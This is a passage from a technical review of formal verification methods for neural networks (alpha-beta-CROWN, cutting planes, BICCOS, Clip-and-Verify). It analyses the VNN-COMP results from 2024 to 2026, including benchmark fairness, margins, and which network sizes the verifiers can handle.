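The multipliers also make the method complete. Suppose the verifier splits both neurons and reaches the case where A is inactive and B is active. This requires x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 0.5, so the case contains no inputs. CROWN does not detect the contradiction. It computes f ≥ −2x + 1, which gives a lower bound of −1 at x = 1. No neuron is left to split, so the verifier cannot settle the case. Xu and colleagues called an LP solver in such situations. With multipliers, the condition x ≤ 0 allows the verifier to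 add 2x, which raises the bound to 1. The condition x ≥ 0.5 also has a multiplier, and increasing both together raises the bound without limit, which shows that the case is empty. Wang and colleagues proved that branch and bound with these multipliers is sound and complete for ReLU networks.

### Many cases at once

All the cases of one instance use the same network and differ only in their split conditions, so a GPU can compute bounds for a large batch of them in one series of matrix operations. The GPU's memory limits the batch size. On the small image classifier, an LP-based verifier using the BaBSR rule processed about 0.4 cases a second. Beta-CROWN processed about 1,800 a second and solved more than 90% of the properties within ten seconds.

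Computing many quick bounds can also prove more than computing a few tight ones. Semidefinite programming can approximate a ReLU network more closely than straight lines do, but it takes more computation. On a classifier of handwritten digits, the semidefinite verifier SDP-FO proved robustness for 43.4% of the test images and took more than 20 hours per image. Wang and colleagues proved it for 70.5%, in 21 seconds per image on average. Attacks showed that at most 76.5% of the images could be robust.

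### Mixed-integer programming and cutting planes

On small networks, alpha-beta-CROWN can also use a mixed-integer programming (MIP) solver, a general optimiser for problems in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each unstable neuron gets a switch s, which is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it is inactive. For a neuron with input z and output h, the constraints are

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ us, and h ≤ z − l(1 − s).

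If s = 1, the constraints force h = z, and if s = 0, they force h = 0. The solver first lets the switches take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the problem into a linear program (LP), and then branches on the switches. In the example at x = 0, the relaxed problem sets B's switch to 0.5, which allows B to be 0.25.

The solver works best when CROWN has already computed tight limits l and u. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested this combination on two benchmarks from the 2021 competition in *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (2022). On oval21, a set of robustness problems for small image classifiers, the combination proved 15 properties, while the best competitors had proved 11. On the larger networks of cifar10-resnet, it proved 46, fewer than the 58 alpha-beta-CROWN had proved. A MIP solver can also compute the limits. For some small networks,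 Wang and colleagues spent up to 80% of the time budget on this before branching began.

Zhang and colleagues found that the MIP solver did well on oval21 because of cutting planes, or cuts. A cut is an extra linear constraint that every real input satisfies but that removes some of the impossible values which the relaxation lets in. The example has a very effective one:

B ≤ 0.5A.

The cut holds for every x from −1 to 1, and it rules out the combination A = 0 and B = 0.25. Since f = A − 2B, the cut implies f ≥ A − A = 0, which proves the property without any split. A cut like this relates neurons to each other, whereas the lines in CROWN bound each neuron separately.

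The existing backward pass could not use such constraints, so Zhang and colleagues extended it in GCP-CROWN, which gives each cut a multiplier that works like β. The cuts come from the commercial solver CPLEX, which runs on the CPU while branch and bound runs on the GPU. The method switches off branching in CPLEX so that the solver spends its time generating cuts. Branch and bound starts without waiting for CPLEX and adds new cuts as they arrive. It processes the easiest cases first and leaves the hard ones until stronger cuts are available.

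The main test used the small image classifier again, with 100 properties and an hour for each:

| Method | Average time (seconds) | Average number of cases | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| LP with BaBSR | 2,368 | 1,021 | 36% |
| Fast and Complete | 695 | 119,523 | 17% |
| Beta-CROWN | 118 | 208,018 | 3% |
| GCP-CROWN | 4 | 2,581 | 0% |

The times come from several papers, so small differences would mean little. The averages count each timeout as 3,600 seconds, so Beta-CROWN's three timeouts account for 108 seconds of its 118-second average, and most of the final improvement comes from those three hard properties. GCP-CROWN solved all 300 properties of the three networks in this benchmark, which no verifier had done before. On oval21 it proved 22 or 23 properties (the paper gives both numbers), about twice as many as the best competitors in 2021. On cifar10-resnet it proved 63, five more than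 alpha-beta-CROWN proved in the competition.

### Cuts from cases already proved

On a large network, a MIP solver may not produce a single cut before time runs out. Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes*, found a source of cuts that needs no such solver. Suppose branch and bound has proved the case in which neurons C and D are both inactive. Inputs of that kind may well exist, but none of them is a counterexample, so the verifier can exclude them from the rest of the search. In terms of switches, the cut is

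s_C + s_D ≥ 1.

In this form the cut is useless within the same search, because every remaining case has either C or D active and so already satisfies it. The method, BICCOS, therefore tries to shorten the cut by dropping the splits that contributed least to the bound and checking whether the case can still be proved without them. If D being inactive is enough alone for a proof, the cut becomes s_D = 1, which gives the verifier new information in every case where it has not yet split D.

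BICCOS changes the search in two ways to find more cuts. Before the main search, it builds several shallow trees of cases, each starting with different splits, because a cut from one tree is valid in all the others. It then keeps only the tree it has expanded most often. Within that tree, it works first on the cases with the fewest splits, since they yield the shortest cuts.

Zhou and colleagues tested BICCOS on two competition benchmarks with networks too large for the MIP solver:

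| Method | CIFAR100: properties proved | TinyImageNet: properties proved |
|---|---|---|
| Beta-CROWN | 119 | 135 |
| GCP-CROWN with MIP cuts | 119 | 134 |
| BICCOS | 125 | 140 |
| Ceiling from attacks | 168 | 157 |

The gain is modest, and on CIFAR100 it leaves 43 instances that the verifier cannot prove and for which the attack finds no counterexample. On a smaller CIFAR-10 classifier, BICCOS raised the share of images proved robust from 47.5% to 54.5%, where the upper bound was 65%.

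### Functions other than ReLU

Splitting a ReLU's input range at zero makes the function exactly linear on each side, but no split makes a sigmoid or a sine linear. Splitting still helps with these functions because straight lines fit a curve more closely over a shorter range. However, the verifier must choose where to split the range as well as which neuron to split. Some operations also have several inputs, such as the multiplication of pairs of computed values in a transformer.

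Shi and colleagues added a general method, GenBaB, to alpha-beta-CROWN. For each nonlinear function in a network, it takes many possible ranges and finds where to split each one so that the total area between the upper and lower lines on the two sides is smallest. It stores these points in a table and looks them up during verification. The table is built once per network, which took 49 seconds for a sigmoid network and almost 13 minutes for a recurrent one.

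To choose which neuron to split, GenBaB estimates the bound that each possible split would give. It works out how the split would change the lines that bound the neuron, then uses linear bounds stored from the first backward pass to propagate the change directly to the input. BaBSR's estimate is less accurate because it discards some of the linear terms.

The main experiment used CIFAR-10 classifiers and left out every image that CROWN could verify or for which PGD found a counterexample. On a network with sine functions in four layers of 100 neurons, alpha-beta-CROWN proved 4 of 100 instances without branching and 60 with GenBaB. Branching with an adapted BaBSR rule and splitting each range in the middle proved only 9. GenBaB's rule for choosing neurons raised this to 56, and its table of dividing points raised it to 60.

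The gains on small vision transformers are equally large but come mostly from splitting ReLUs, which these networks also contain. On one of them, the number of proofs rose from 3 to 72, out of at most 92 possible, but splitting only the ReLUs already gave 70. On the power-grid benchmark, the verifier proved 16 instances without branching, 21 by splitting only ReLUs and 22 with GenBaB.

### Clip-and-Verify

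Keeping the old limits after a split saves time but ignores information from the split. In the example, splitting A failed because the verifier kept using B's original limits, even though an input split at the same point proved the property. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) introduced a way to update the limits after each split that takes little computation. Kaulen and colleagues list it as that year's main addition to alpha-beta-CROWN.

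In the example, if A is inactive, then x ≤ 0, so the verifier can shrink the input range to [−1, 0]. B's upper limit then falls from 0.5 to −0.5, which makes B inactive and proves this case. If A is active, the range shrinks to [0, 1] and B's lower limit rises from −1.5 to −0.5. The bound becomes 0 in this case too, so the split, which did not help before, now proves the property.

In a deep network, a split neuron is not a simple function of the input. But the verifier has stored linear bounds for it, and these turn the split into a condition of the form g·x + h ≤ 0. The method uses the condition in two ways:

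- Relaxed clipping replaces the input box by the smallest box that contains all the inputs satisfying the condition, which takes one short formula per input. The verifier then re-evaluates its stored linear bounds over the smaller box. For a network with three hidden layers and 800 to 1,600 unstable neurons, this took 0.3 seconds per case, while repeating the backward passes took 10.
- Complete clipping keeps the slanted boundary instead of rounding it out to a box. It computes new limits for selected neurons, again with a multiplier for each condition. One round took 0.0028 seconds on a GPU, compared with 2.47 seconds for the commercial optimiser Gurobi.

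Conditions can also come from the output. With α = 1 in the example, the linear bound is 0.5x − 0.5. This exceeds −0.25 whenever x is above 0.5, so that part of the range needs no further work. On the rest of the range, B is always inactive and f is at least 0. Clipping therefore proves the property without splitting. A slope of α = 0.5 gives the best overall bound, but that bound is −0.5 everywhere, so it doesn't prove the property on any part of the range.

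Zhou and colleagues measured the effect on three benchmarks that the verifier solves by splitting inputs. They include LSNC, which covers controller stability, and nn4sys, which covers networks inside computer systems such as databases.

| Benchmark | Cases without clipping | Cases, relaxed | Cases, complete | Time, relaxed (s) | Time, complete (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSNC | 142.3 million | 92.4 million | 5.3 million | 99 | 84 |
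| ACAS Xu | 7.2 million | 3.1 million | 1.5 million | 151 | 169 |
| nn4sys | 4.4 million | 2.7 million | 2.1 million | 1,194 | 2,846 |

Complete clipping removed 96% of the cases on LSNC. But fewer cases do not always mean less time, and on nn4sys complete clipping took more than twice as long as relaxed clipping. The number of properties proved rose by one on ACAS Xu and stayed the same on LSNC and nn4sys.

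The benefit was clearer on harder problems. Combined with BICCOS, clipping raised the number of proofs from 121 to 131 on CIFAR100 and from 138 to 144 on TinyImageNet. It also let the verifier prove stability properties of controllers over wide ranges of states, which it had failed to do within three days without clipping.

### How other verifiers work

Most of the other leading verifiers also enclose the network's behaviour in simple shapes and split the problem where these are too loose. They differ mainly in which shapes they use and how they organise the splitting.

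NeuralSAT treats verification as a logic problem and adapts clause learning, a technique from programs that solve logical formulas. When it finds that no counterexample can have a certain combination of active and inactive neurons, it records a clause that rules out the combination and never explores it again. The cuts in BICCOS also rule out such combinations, but they are linear constraints used to tighten the bounds, whereas NeuralSAT uses its clauses for logical deduction.

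PyRAT and CORA, which comes from the Technical University of Munich, use zonotopes. A zonotope is a set of points of the form

c + e₁g₁ + e₂g₂ + …,

where c is a fixed centre, the g's are fixed directions, and each e can be any number from −1 to 1. A linear layer turns one zonotope into another exactly. An unstable ReLU adds a new direction to cover its approximation error. Because different neurons share the same e's, a zonotope preserves relations between them that plain intervals lose. In the example, a standard zonotope gives −0.5, the same as the best slope in alpha-CROWN.

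PyRAT splits inputs on small problems and neurons on larger ReLU networks. CORA splits both at once. It also repeatedly narrows the set of inputs that could still lead to a violation, which is similar to clipping.

Nnenum and NNV use star sets, which are like zonotopes except that the e's must also satisfy a list of linear constraints. When such a verifier splits a ReLU, it adds the split condition to the list, so it can describe the outputs of a ReLU network exactly as a collection of star sets. Finding the limits of a star set generally requires solving a linear program, so both tools start with coarse approximations and use exact sets only if those fail. NNV first searches for counterexamples by running the network on sample inputs. For large networks, it also has a statistical method with only probabilistic guarantees.

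These approaches now overlap. Nnenum has added bounds similar to CROWN's, and SuperSimple uses the auto_LiRPA library. Vibecheck combines optimised slopes, zonotopes, star sets and a MIP solver with its own branch and bound on a GPU.

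## Who has won, and what does a win show?

Alpha-beta-CROWN has won every edition of the competition that had a ranking, which means all of them except the first. Wyllie (2024), in *Zhang team reaches new heights in neural network verification*, a UIUC news article, counts four wins in a row from 2021 to 2024, and the verifier came first again in 2025 and 2026. The places below it have changed much more, as the last three editions show:

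| Edition | Verifiers in the ranking | Regular benchmarks | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 8 | 12 | alpha-beta-CROWN | PyRAT | Marabou |
| 2025 | 7 | 16 | alpha-beta-CROWN | NeuralSAT | PyRAT |
| 2026 | 13 | 24 | alpha-beta-CROWN | Vibecheck | PyRAT |

Marabou, whose team included Guy Katz and Clark Barrett, two of the researchers behind Reluplex, did not enter in 2025 or 2026. NeuralSAT came last in 2024, second in 2025 and fourth in 2026. Nnenum fell from fourth in 2024 to sixth in 2025 and eleventh in 2026.

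### The margins

A verifier can earn at most 100 on each benchmark, so the highest possible total was 1,600 in 2025 and 2,400 in 2026. Dividing each total by the number of benchmarks makes the two years easier to compare:

| Verifier | 2025 total | 2025 average | 2026 total | 2026 average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| alpha-beta-CROWN | 1566.9 | 97.9 | 2344.0 | 97.7 |
| Vibecheck | did not enter | | 2278.6 | 94.9 |
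| PyRAT | 1228.4 | 76.8 | 1813.6 | 75.6 |
| NeuralSAT | 1430.2 | 89.4 | 1725.5 | 71.9 |

The winner's average hardly moved, but its lead over second place shrank from 8.5 points per benchmark to 2.7. Among the older rivals, PyRAT's average stayed about the same and NeuralSAT's fell, so the narrower margin is entirely due to Vibecheck, a newcomer. NeuralSAT lost about 140 points in 2026 because of wrong verdicts on two benchmarks. If it had returned "unknown" on those instances, it would have finished third, ahead of PyRAT.

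The organisers ranked the 2025 verifiers twice, because rounding made some counterexamples violate a property on one machine and satisfy it on another. Kaulen and colleagues report a strict ranking, which gave the totals above, and a second that allowed an error of one millionth. In the second, alpha-beta-CROWN scored 1600.0, the highest possible total, NeuralSAT scored 1360.1 and PyRAT scored 1218.5. The first four places were the same in both rankings.

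Alpha-beta-CROWN has also done well on the unusual problems of the extended track. In 2026 it scored 600.0 there, again the maximum, while Vibecheck scored 574.0 and PyRAT 478.0. For 2024, Wyllie reports that it came first on every benchmark in both tracks. (Wyllie counts 21 benchmarks that year, but Brix and colleagues list 20.)

### The winning team

The team began work on the verifier in 2020. Huan Zhang, a professor of electrical and computer engineering at UIUC, leads the team. He was the first author of the 2018 paper that introduced CROWN. In the early years, several universities shared the work. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* lists Carnegie Mellon, UCLA, Drexel, UIUC and Columbia.

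By 2024 most of the team was at UIUC, but Zhang still shared the lead with Zhouxing Shi of UCLA, first author of the GenBaB paper. The team also included Kaidi Xu of Drexel, first author of *Fast and Complete*, and a Duke student who was interning at UIUC. In 2025 and 2026 every member was from UIUC, with Xiangru Zhong as student lead and Zhang as faculty advisor. The overview tables in both years' reports still list UCLA, Drexel, Duke and RWTH Aachen beside UIUC, but the team lists include nobody from those four.

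Only Zhang, Zhong and Duo Zhou are listed as team members in all three years from 2024 to 2026. Six of the nine members in 2026 were not on the team in 2025. The verifier has kept winning while most of the people working on it changed, which suggests that much of its advantage comes from the accumulated code and published methods.

The team added roughly one of those methods a year. The 2021 version already had optimised slopes and multipliers for split neurons. The team added general cutting planes in 2022, branching on functions other than ReLU in 2023, BICCOS in 2024 and Clip-and-Verify in 2025. In its description for 2026, the team announces nothing new and lists the same seven pieces of work as in 2024. It may have made improvements that it did not describe, but its 2026 win does not seem to depend on a new published idea.

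### Vibecheck

Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University built the runner-up in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, mostly using the model Opus 4.8. They call it "vibe-coded", a term for software made by telling an AI system what to build and letting it write the code. Ladner and colleagues cite Bak's blog post about the process, *Verifying neural networks with vibe coding* (July 2026).

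Vibecheck attempted every benchmark in both tracks and gave no wrong verdict. In the regular track, it settled 3,108 of the 3,373 instances, 56 fewer than alpha-beta-CROWN. Five other verifiers in the 2026 ranking were not in the 2025 one, and the best of them, Bright, came seventh. Vibecheck also did far better than the same group's older verifier, nnenum, which scored 489.3. Nnenum ran on the machine without a GPU, which explains part of the gap.

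This result suggests that the leading methods can be reproduced. Vibecheck relies mostly on published techniques, including slopes optimised in the style of alpha-CROWN, and Wehbe and Bak describe only one component, its GPU branch and bound, as "maybe new". Two people with a programming agent were able to combine these techniques into a program that nearly matched the product of six years' work.

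But the two people were experienced. Bak supervised the development of nnenum, has co-written the report on every edition since 2021, and is one of the competition's two general chairs, according to VNN-COMP. They also had unusually good material to work from. Alpha-beta-CROWN is open-source, and its team publishes the exact version it submits each year. The organisers publish the benchmarks and every verifier's results, so the developer of a new verifier can compare its verdicts with thousands of earlier ones. The language model may have seen much of this code in training. Vibecheck's second place therefore shows that experts can now rebuild the state of the art quickly once it is public, but not that they could have reached it without the earlier research.

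Bright gives a second, less striking indication. Max Peeperkorn and Elena Botoeva of the University of Kent wrote it as a research tool, using published bound propagation methods that include alpha-CROWN and Beta-CROWN. It is still under development, supports only ReLU networks with fully connected and convolutional layers, and entered 11 of the 24 regular benchmarks. On those 11 it averaged 91 points, against 99.9 for alpha-beta-CROWN. It placed seventh mostly because each of the 13 benchmarks it did not enter counted as zero.

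### Convergence on one approach

Kaulen and colleagues observed in 2025 that the best verifiers "seem to converge" on linear bound propagation on a GPU combined with branch and bound. Ladner and colleagues repeat the observation for 2026. Teams have also moved toward machines with GPUs. In 2024, the verifiers in second to fifth place all ran on the machine without a GPU. In 2026, the top eight all used a machine with a GPU, including PyRAT, whose team had chosen the machine without a GPU in both previous years.

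The verifiers have not fully converged. PyRAT, which came third, uses zonotopes, although it also runs branch and bound on a GPU. NNV, which came fifth, uses a GPU only for its statistical method and runs everything else on the CPU. The shared method also has more than one source. A different group proposed DeepPoly at about the same time as CROWN, and the two are mathematically equivalent. DeepPoly is cited as a source for several verifiers, including Bright.

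The competition's short time limits may strengthen the trend, because they suit methods that compute many bounds quickly in parallel. A method that could prove harder properties but needed several hours would score nothing. The results are therefore good evidence that GPU bound propagation is the best approach under these conditions, but weaker evidence about what would work best without a time limit.

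### Does the winner set its own exam?

The alpha-beta-CROWN team proposed seven of the 24 regular benchmarks in 2026: NN4Sys (with researchers from Northeastern University), ViT, LSNC-ReLU, CIFAR100, TinyImageNet, Yolo and SoundnessBench. One could object that the winner helps choose the problems it is scored on. A proposer knows the networks well, can choose network types that its own program supports, and can pick instances that are hard for other programs but solvable by its own.

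Adding up the scores separately for the two groups of benchmarks gives a mixed answer:

| Verifier | Total on the team's seven | Average | Total on the other seventeen | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| alpha-beta-CROWN | 644 | 92.0 | 1,700 | 100.0 |
| Vibecheck | 646 | 92.3 | 1,633 | 96.0 |
| PyRAT | 381 | 54.4 | 1,433 | 84.3 |
| NeuralSAT | 353 | 50.4 | 1,373 | 80.7 |

Alpha-beta-CROWN would have won even without the seven benchmarks its own team proposed. It had the top score, sometimes shared, on all seventeen others. The three it did not top, ViT, TinyImageNet and SoundnessBench, were among its team's seven. Vibecheck scored slightly higher on the team's seven benchmarks combined, so the winner's lead came entirely from benchmarks that other people proposed.

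The order at the top also stays the same without the benchmarks proposed by groups that entered a verifier. On the remaining 11 benchmarks, alpha-beta-CROWN scored 1,100, the maximum, while Vibecheck scored about 1,057 and PyRAT about 936.

Vibecheck's small lead on the seven, though, depends on a single wrong verdict by alpha-beta-CROWN on SoundnessBench. If alpha-beta-CROWN had answered "unknown" instead, it would have led by about 661 points to 636. It also settled more of the 1,006 instances in its team's benchmarks, 859 to Vibecheck's 828. That difference accounts for 31 of the 56 instances that separated the two tools overall.

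The objection applies more strongly to the lower-ranked verifiers. PyRAT trailed the winner by about 38 points per benchmark on the team's seven benchmarks and by about 16 on the other seventeen. NeuralSAT shows a similar pattern, partly because its wrong verdicts on SoundnessBench reduced its score there to zero. The most extreme case is LSNC-ReLU, a benchmark on the stability of controllers. Alpha-beta-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 80 of its instances, while no other verifier proved any, and PyRAT lost 90 points.

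These gaps may arise because the benchmarks the team proposes favour its own methods, or because they are harder and so let the best verifiers pull ahead. The scores cannot show which explanation is right, and Vibecheck's results fit both, since it uses many of the same methods. Either way, the team's benchmarks widen the gap between the top two and the rest but do not decide who comes first.

Some people have also had ties to both the organisers and a competing team. Christopher Brix of RWTH Aachen, the first author of the 2024 report, helped develop alpha-beta-CROWN in 2023 and 2024, though the team notes that he did not work on any of the competition's benchmarks. Bak and his fellow general chair, Taylor Johnson of Vanderbilt, also belong to competing teams. Such overlaps are hard to avoid in a small field. The organisers publish the result files and scoring scripts, so anyone can recalculate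 the ranking.

### What the points measure

A verifier's score is relative to the best result on the same benchmark, so it measures rank but is a poor measure of how much of the problem anyone has solved. On ViT, for example, alpha-beta-CROWN settled 123 of 200 instances, more than any competitor except ACT, but scored only 61.5 because ACT reported proofs for all 200. If ACT had not been ranked, the same 123 proofs would have scored 100.

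The number of settled instances is a more direct measure, though safeNLP alone supplies almost a third of them:

| Verifier | Settled, of 3,373 | Share | Proofs | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| alpha-beta-CROWN | 3,164 | 94% | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| Vibecheck | 3,108 | 92% | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| PyRAT | 2,679 | 79% | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 78% | 1,639 | 998 |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 46% | 544 | 1,007 |

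Konstantin Kaulen intended his tool SuperSimple as a baseline. It does no branching and settled about half as many instances as the winner. It found 85% as many counterexamples but only 27% as many proofs. The more elaborate methods therefore matter mainly for proofs, and many of the counterexamples are easy to find.

The top two are also hard to tell apart on much of the exam. On ten of the 24 regular benchmarks, both settled every instance, so these contributed nothing to the difference between them. On the seventeen benchmarks from other proposers, the winner's lead of 67 points came almost entirely from three:

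| Benchmark | Instances | alpha-beta-CROWN | Vibecheck | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic Signs Recognition | 45 | 36 | 22 | 38.9 |
| Challenging Certified Training | 60 | 38 | 33 | 13.2 |
| VGGNet16 | 18 | 18 | 16 | 11.1 |

Just 21 instances thus produced 63 of the 67 points in the winner's lead. On the traffic sign networks, every settled instance was a counterexample and neither verifier proved any property, so the largest part of the lead reflects a better search for counterexamples, not tighter bounds. No single benchmark decided first place, since alpha-beta-CROWN would have led by about 26 points even without the traffic signs. But a 67-point lead is small and rests on few instances, so it is weak evidence that one program is generally better than the other. The winner's lead of more than 500 points over PyRAT is much stronger evidence.

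### The part played by tuning

It is hard to say how much of a verifier's score comes from its developers' tuning, because the organisers do not also run the verifiers with default settings. NeuralSAT, whose team does no tuning, came second in 2025 with about 91% of the total scored by the winner, alpha-beta-CROWN. A verifier can therefore place high without careful tuning, but the two tools differ in too many other ways for the gap between their scores to measure the effect of tuning.

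Another approach, automated algorithm configuration, is to let a program search for good settings. Kaulen and Holger Hoos applied it to the winning verifier in *Automated algorithm configuration of α,β-CROWN*, a paper for the 2026 Symposium on AI Verification. One reason Kaulen gives for building SuperSimple is that leading verifiers are hard to configure. SuperSimple's results indicate what a user without specialist knowledge or large computers could expect to achieve.

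## Which networks can the verifiers handle, and has that grown?

The networks in the 2026 regular track range from a few hundred parameters (weights and biases) to 138 million, and alpha-beta-CROWN settled 94% of the instances. The table lists eleven of the 24 benchmarks by the size of their largest network, with figures from Ladner and colleagues. No size is listed for the benchmark in the last row. The three columns on the right give alpha-beta-CROWN's results.

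| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Property | Proofs | Counterexamples | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSNC-ReLU | 275 | 6 | A controller keeps a simulated drone stable | 68 | 12 | 100% |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | Collision-avoidance rules | 139 | 47 | 100% |
| ViT | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | Local robustness, radius 1/255 | 123 | 0 | 61.5% |
| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,288 | Local robustness, five radii | 0 | 36 | 80.0% |
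| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | Local robustness, radius 1/255 | 139 | 38 | 88.5% |
| CIFAR100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | Local robustness, radius 1/255 | 127 | 33 | 80.0% |
| MetaRoom | 0.5–7.4 million | 5,376 | Same label after a tiny camera movement | 93 | 6 | 99.0% |
| TLL | 17,000–67 million | 2 | Output stays on one side of a threshold | 20 | 12 | 100% |
| cGAN | 0.5–68 million | 5 | A generated image shows a car at the requested distance | 8 | 12 | 95.2% |
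| VGGNet16 | 138 million | up to 150,528 | Same label when chosen pixels change | 18 | 0 | 100% |
| Challenging Certified Training | not listed | 3,072 or more | Local robustness, radius 1/255 to 8/255 | 27 | 11 | 63.3% |

A radius of 1/255 lets every pixel value change by one step of brightness.

Some of the listed input counts are upper limits on how many inputs a property varies. A VGGNet16 property may vary a single pixel. For Collins RUL CNN, a benchmark about the remaining life of aircraft parts, the overview lists 400 to 800 inputs, but the robustness properties vary at most 16. The overview also lists 1 to 308 inputs for Yolo, an object detector. The detector reads images of 3 × 52 × 52 = 8,112 values, so that figure seems to be copied from the NN4Sys entry.

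### Size against difficulty

The share settled does not fall as the networks get larger. ViT, whose networks have about 70,000 parameters, has the lowest share in the table. VGGNet16 is nearly 2,000 times as large, and alpha-beta-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties. PyRAT, the verifier in third place, proved 15 of those 18 but none of the 68 properties that hold for LSNC-ReLU, whose network has 275 parameters. It found 8 of the 12 counterexamples for LSNC-ReLU, so it was able to run that network.

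The instances that alpha-beta-CROWN failed to settle are a better guide to what is difficult. Of these 209 instances, 205 came from seven benchmarks: ViT (77), CIFAR100 (40), CORA (28), TinyImageNet (23), Challenging Certified Training (22), traffic signs (9) and Yolo (6). CORA is a set of small image classifiers from the team behind the verifier of the same name. In all seven benchmarks, the input is an image and every pixel may change at once. The other 17 benchmarks account for four unsettled instances, including the SoundnessBench instance on which alpha-beta-CROWN gave a wrong verdict.

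### How many inputs vary, and by how much

Splitting the input ranges is practical only when few inputs vary. Halving the range of each of five inputs gives 2⁵ = 32 pieces. Doing the same for the 3,072 values of a small colour image would give 2³⁰⁷², or about 10⁹²⁵.

This is why the largest TLL networks are easy to verify. TLL stands for two-level lattice, a special architecture with known fast verification methods. Each network has one output and two inputs, each ranging from −2 to 2. The networks are also smaller than their parameter counts suggest. The original networks have several parallel branches, which their proposer, James Ferlez of the University of California, Irvine, merged into one fully connected network so that more verifiers could read it. Most of the resulting weights are zero. In the published list, alpha-beta-CROWN took 1.0 seconds on the first property it proved and 7.6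 seconds on the last.

Verifiers can split the input ranges of the cGAN networks because these networks have only five inputs, although the images inside them make them look harder to verify. A generator turns the five numbers (the requested distance and four values that control the surroundings) into a picture of a car on a road, with up to 64 by 64 pixels. A second network estimates the distance from the picture, and the property compares this estimate with the requested distance.

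Verifiers can handle many inputs if each varies very little. In the MetaRoom benchmark, all 5,376 pixel values can change, but only as much as they would if the camera moved by about a hundredth of a millimetre or turned by 0.00025 degrees. Alpha-beta-CROWN settled 99 of the 100 instances, and six other verifiers settled at least 96.

A very large radius also makes an instance easy, because counterexamples become common. The traffic sign benchmark has five instances for each of nine images, at radii of 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15 steps of brightness. In the published list, eight of the nine unsettled instances fall at the start of a group of five, where the smallest radius should be. Alpha-beta-CROWN's search times also mostly fall from one line to the next within each group. On one image, for example, it took 246 seconds, then 3.4, 2.2 and 1.8. If the list follows the order of the radii, the verifier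 found counterexamples quickly at the larger ones and could neither prove nor refute most of the properties at the smallest. The hardest radii are therefore in between, where the verifier's bounds are too loose to prove the property and its attacks have trouble finding a counterexample.

### Unstable neurons, architecture and training

More neurons tend to become unstable when more inputs vary or when inputs vary over wider ranges. The total number of neurons matters less. VGGNet16 has 13.6 million neurons, according to *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)*, and no verifier could split more than a tiny fraction of them. But each neuron in its first layer reads only a small patch of the image, so when one pixel varies, almost all of that layer keeps fixed values.

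The ReluSplitter benchmark, which includes networks rewritten to have more unstable neurons, gives a rough idea of the effect of those neurons. Its 120 instances are based on four older benchmarks, including ACAS Xu. Alpha-beta-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 120. PyRAT settled only 94, although it settled every instance of the original ACAS Xu benchmark. Unstable neurons may explain only part of PyRAT's drop, because the published totals mix rewritten and original networks, and the other three source benchmarks may be harder than ACAS Xu.

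ViT and CIFAR100 allow a closer comparison, since both have 3,072 inputs and a radius of 1/255. Among the instances without a known counterexample, alpha-beta-CROWN proved 76% on CIFAR100 (127 of 167) and 61.5% on ViT (123 of 200). Yet the CIFAR100 networks have over 30 times as many parameters. ViT's networks are vision transformers, which multiply computed values by each other and apply functions other than ReLU. Their proposers had already simplified them to two or three layers with three attention heads, and had replaced one standard operation, layer normalisation, with an easier one. (This leaves aside ACT's 200 reported proofs, which are doubtful.)

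The two benchmarks also differ in training, so architecture may not be the whole explanation. The ViT networks were trained mainly with adversarial training, which uses attacked images. The CIFAR100 networks were trained mostly with certified training, which optimizes a network to have tight bounds. The alpha-beta-CROWN team chose the mix of training methods with the competition in mind. Certified training alone produced inaccurate networks that could be verified even with plain interval bounds, while nobody could verify the networks produced by adversarial training alone.

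The team measured the result on four CIFAR-100 networks before the 2022 competition. The last column divides the share of test images that CROWN could prove robust by the share that survived an attack:

| Network | Layers | ReLUs | Images that survive the attack | Images CROWN proves | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| small | 11 | 55,460 | 37.9% | 20.1% | 53% |
| medium | 19 | 55,460 | 40.4% | 29.1% | 72% |
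| large | 21 | 286,820 | 39.3% | 29.9% | 76% |
| super | 21 | 68,836 | 38.8% | 27.5% | 71% |

The smallest network was the hardest to verify, and the one with the most ReLUs was the easiest. Training explains some of this, because certified training had a weight of 99% for the large network and 95% for the small and medium ones. It does not explain why the small network was harder to verify than the medium one.

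Size does make some difference when other things are equal. For the Challenging Certified Training benchmark, Konstantin Kaulen trained a seven-layer convolutional network and a wider version of it for each of three tasks. He then ran alpha-beta-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each:

| Dataset and radius | Timeouts, standard width | Timeouts, wide |
|---|---|---|
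| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 6.6% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 2.4% | 4.0% |

Extra width roughly doubled the timeouts in two of the three tasks and made no difference in the third. The choice of task had a larger effect. The CIFAR-10 networks for radius 8/255 caused far fewer timeouts than those for 2/255, although the region to verify was much larger. They are also much less accurate (at standard width, they classify 57% of test images correctly, compared with 84% for the 2/255 network), so more of their instances are trivial because the network misclassifies the original image. But they classify only about a third fewer images correctly, while timeouts fell by at least four fifths, so the trivial instances probably explain only part of the drop.

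### VGGNet16, instance by instance

VGGNet16 is an image classifier from 2014 that sorts photographs into the categories of ImageNet, a large public collection. Stanley Bak proposed it as a benchmark in 2022 to push verifiers towards larger networks. For each property, he randomly chose an image and the pixels that may change. The varying inputs range from a single pixel to all 150,528 values of the image (224 × 224 pixels in three colours).

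Ladner and colleagues do not list the number of pixels or the radius for each instance. They do list the running times, which divide the 18 instances into three groups:

| Instances | alpha-beta-CROWN (s) | Vibecheck (s) | PyRAT (s) | NeuralSAT (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
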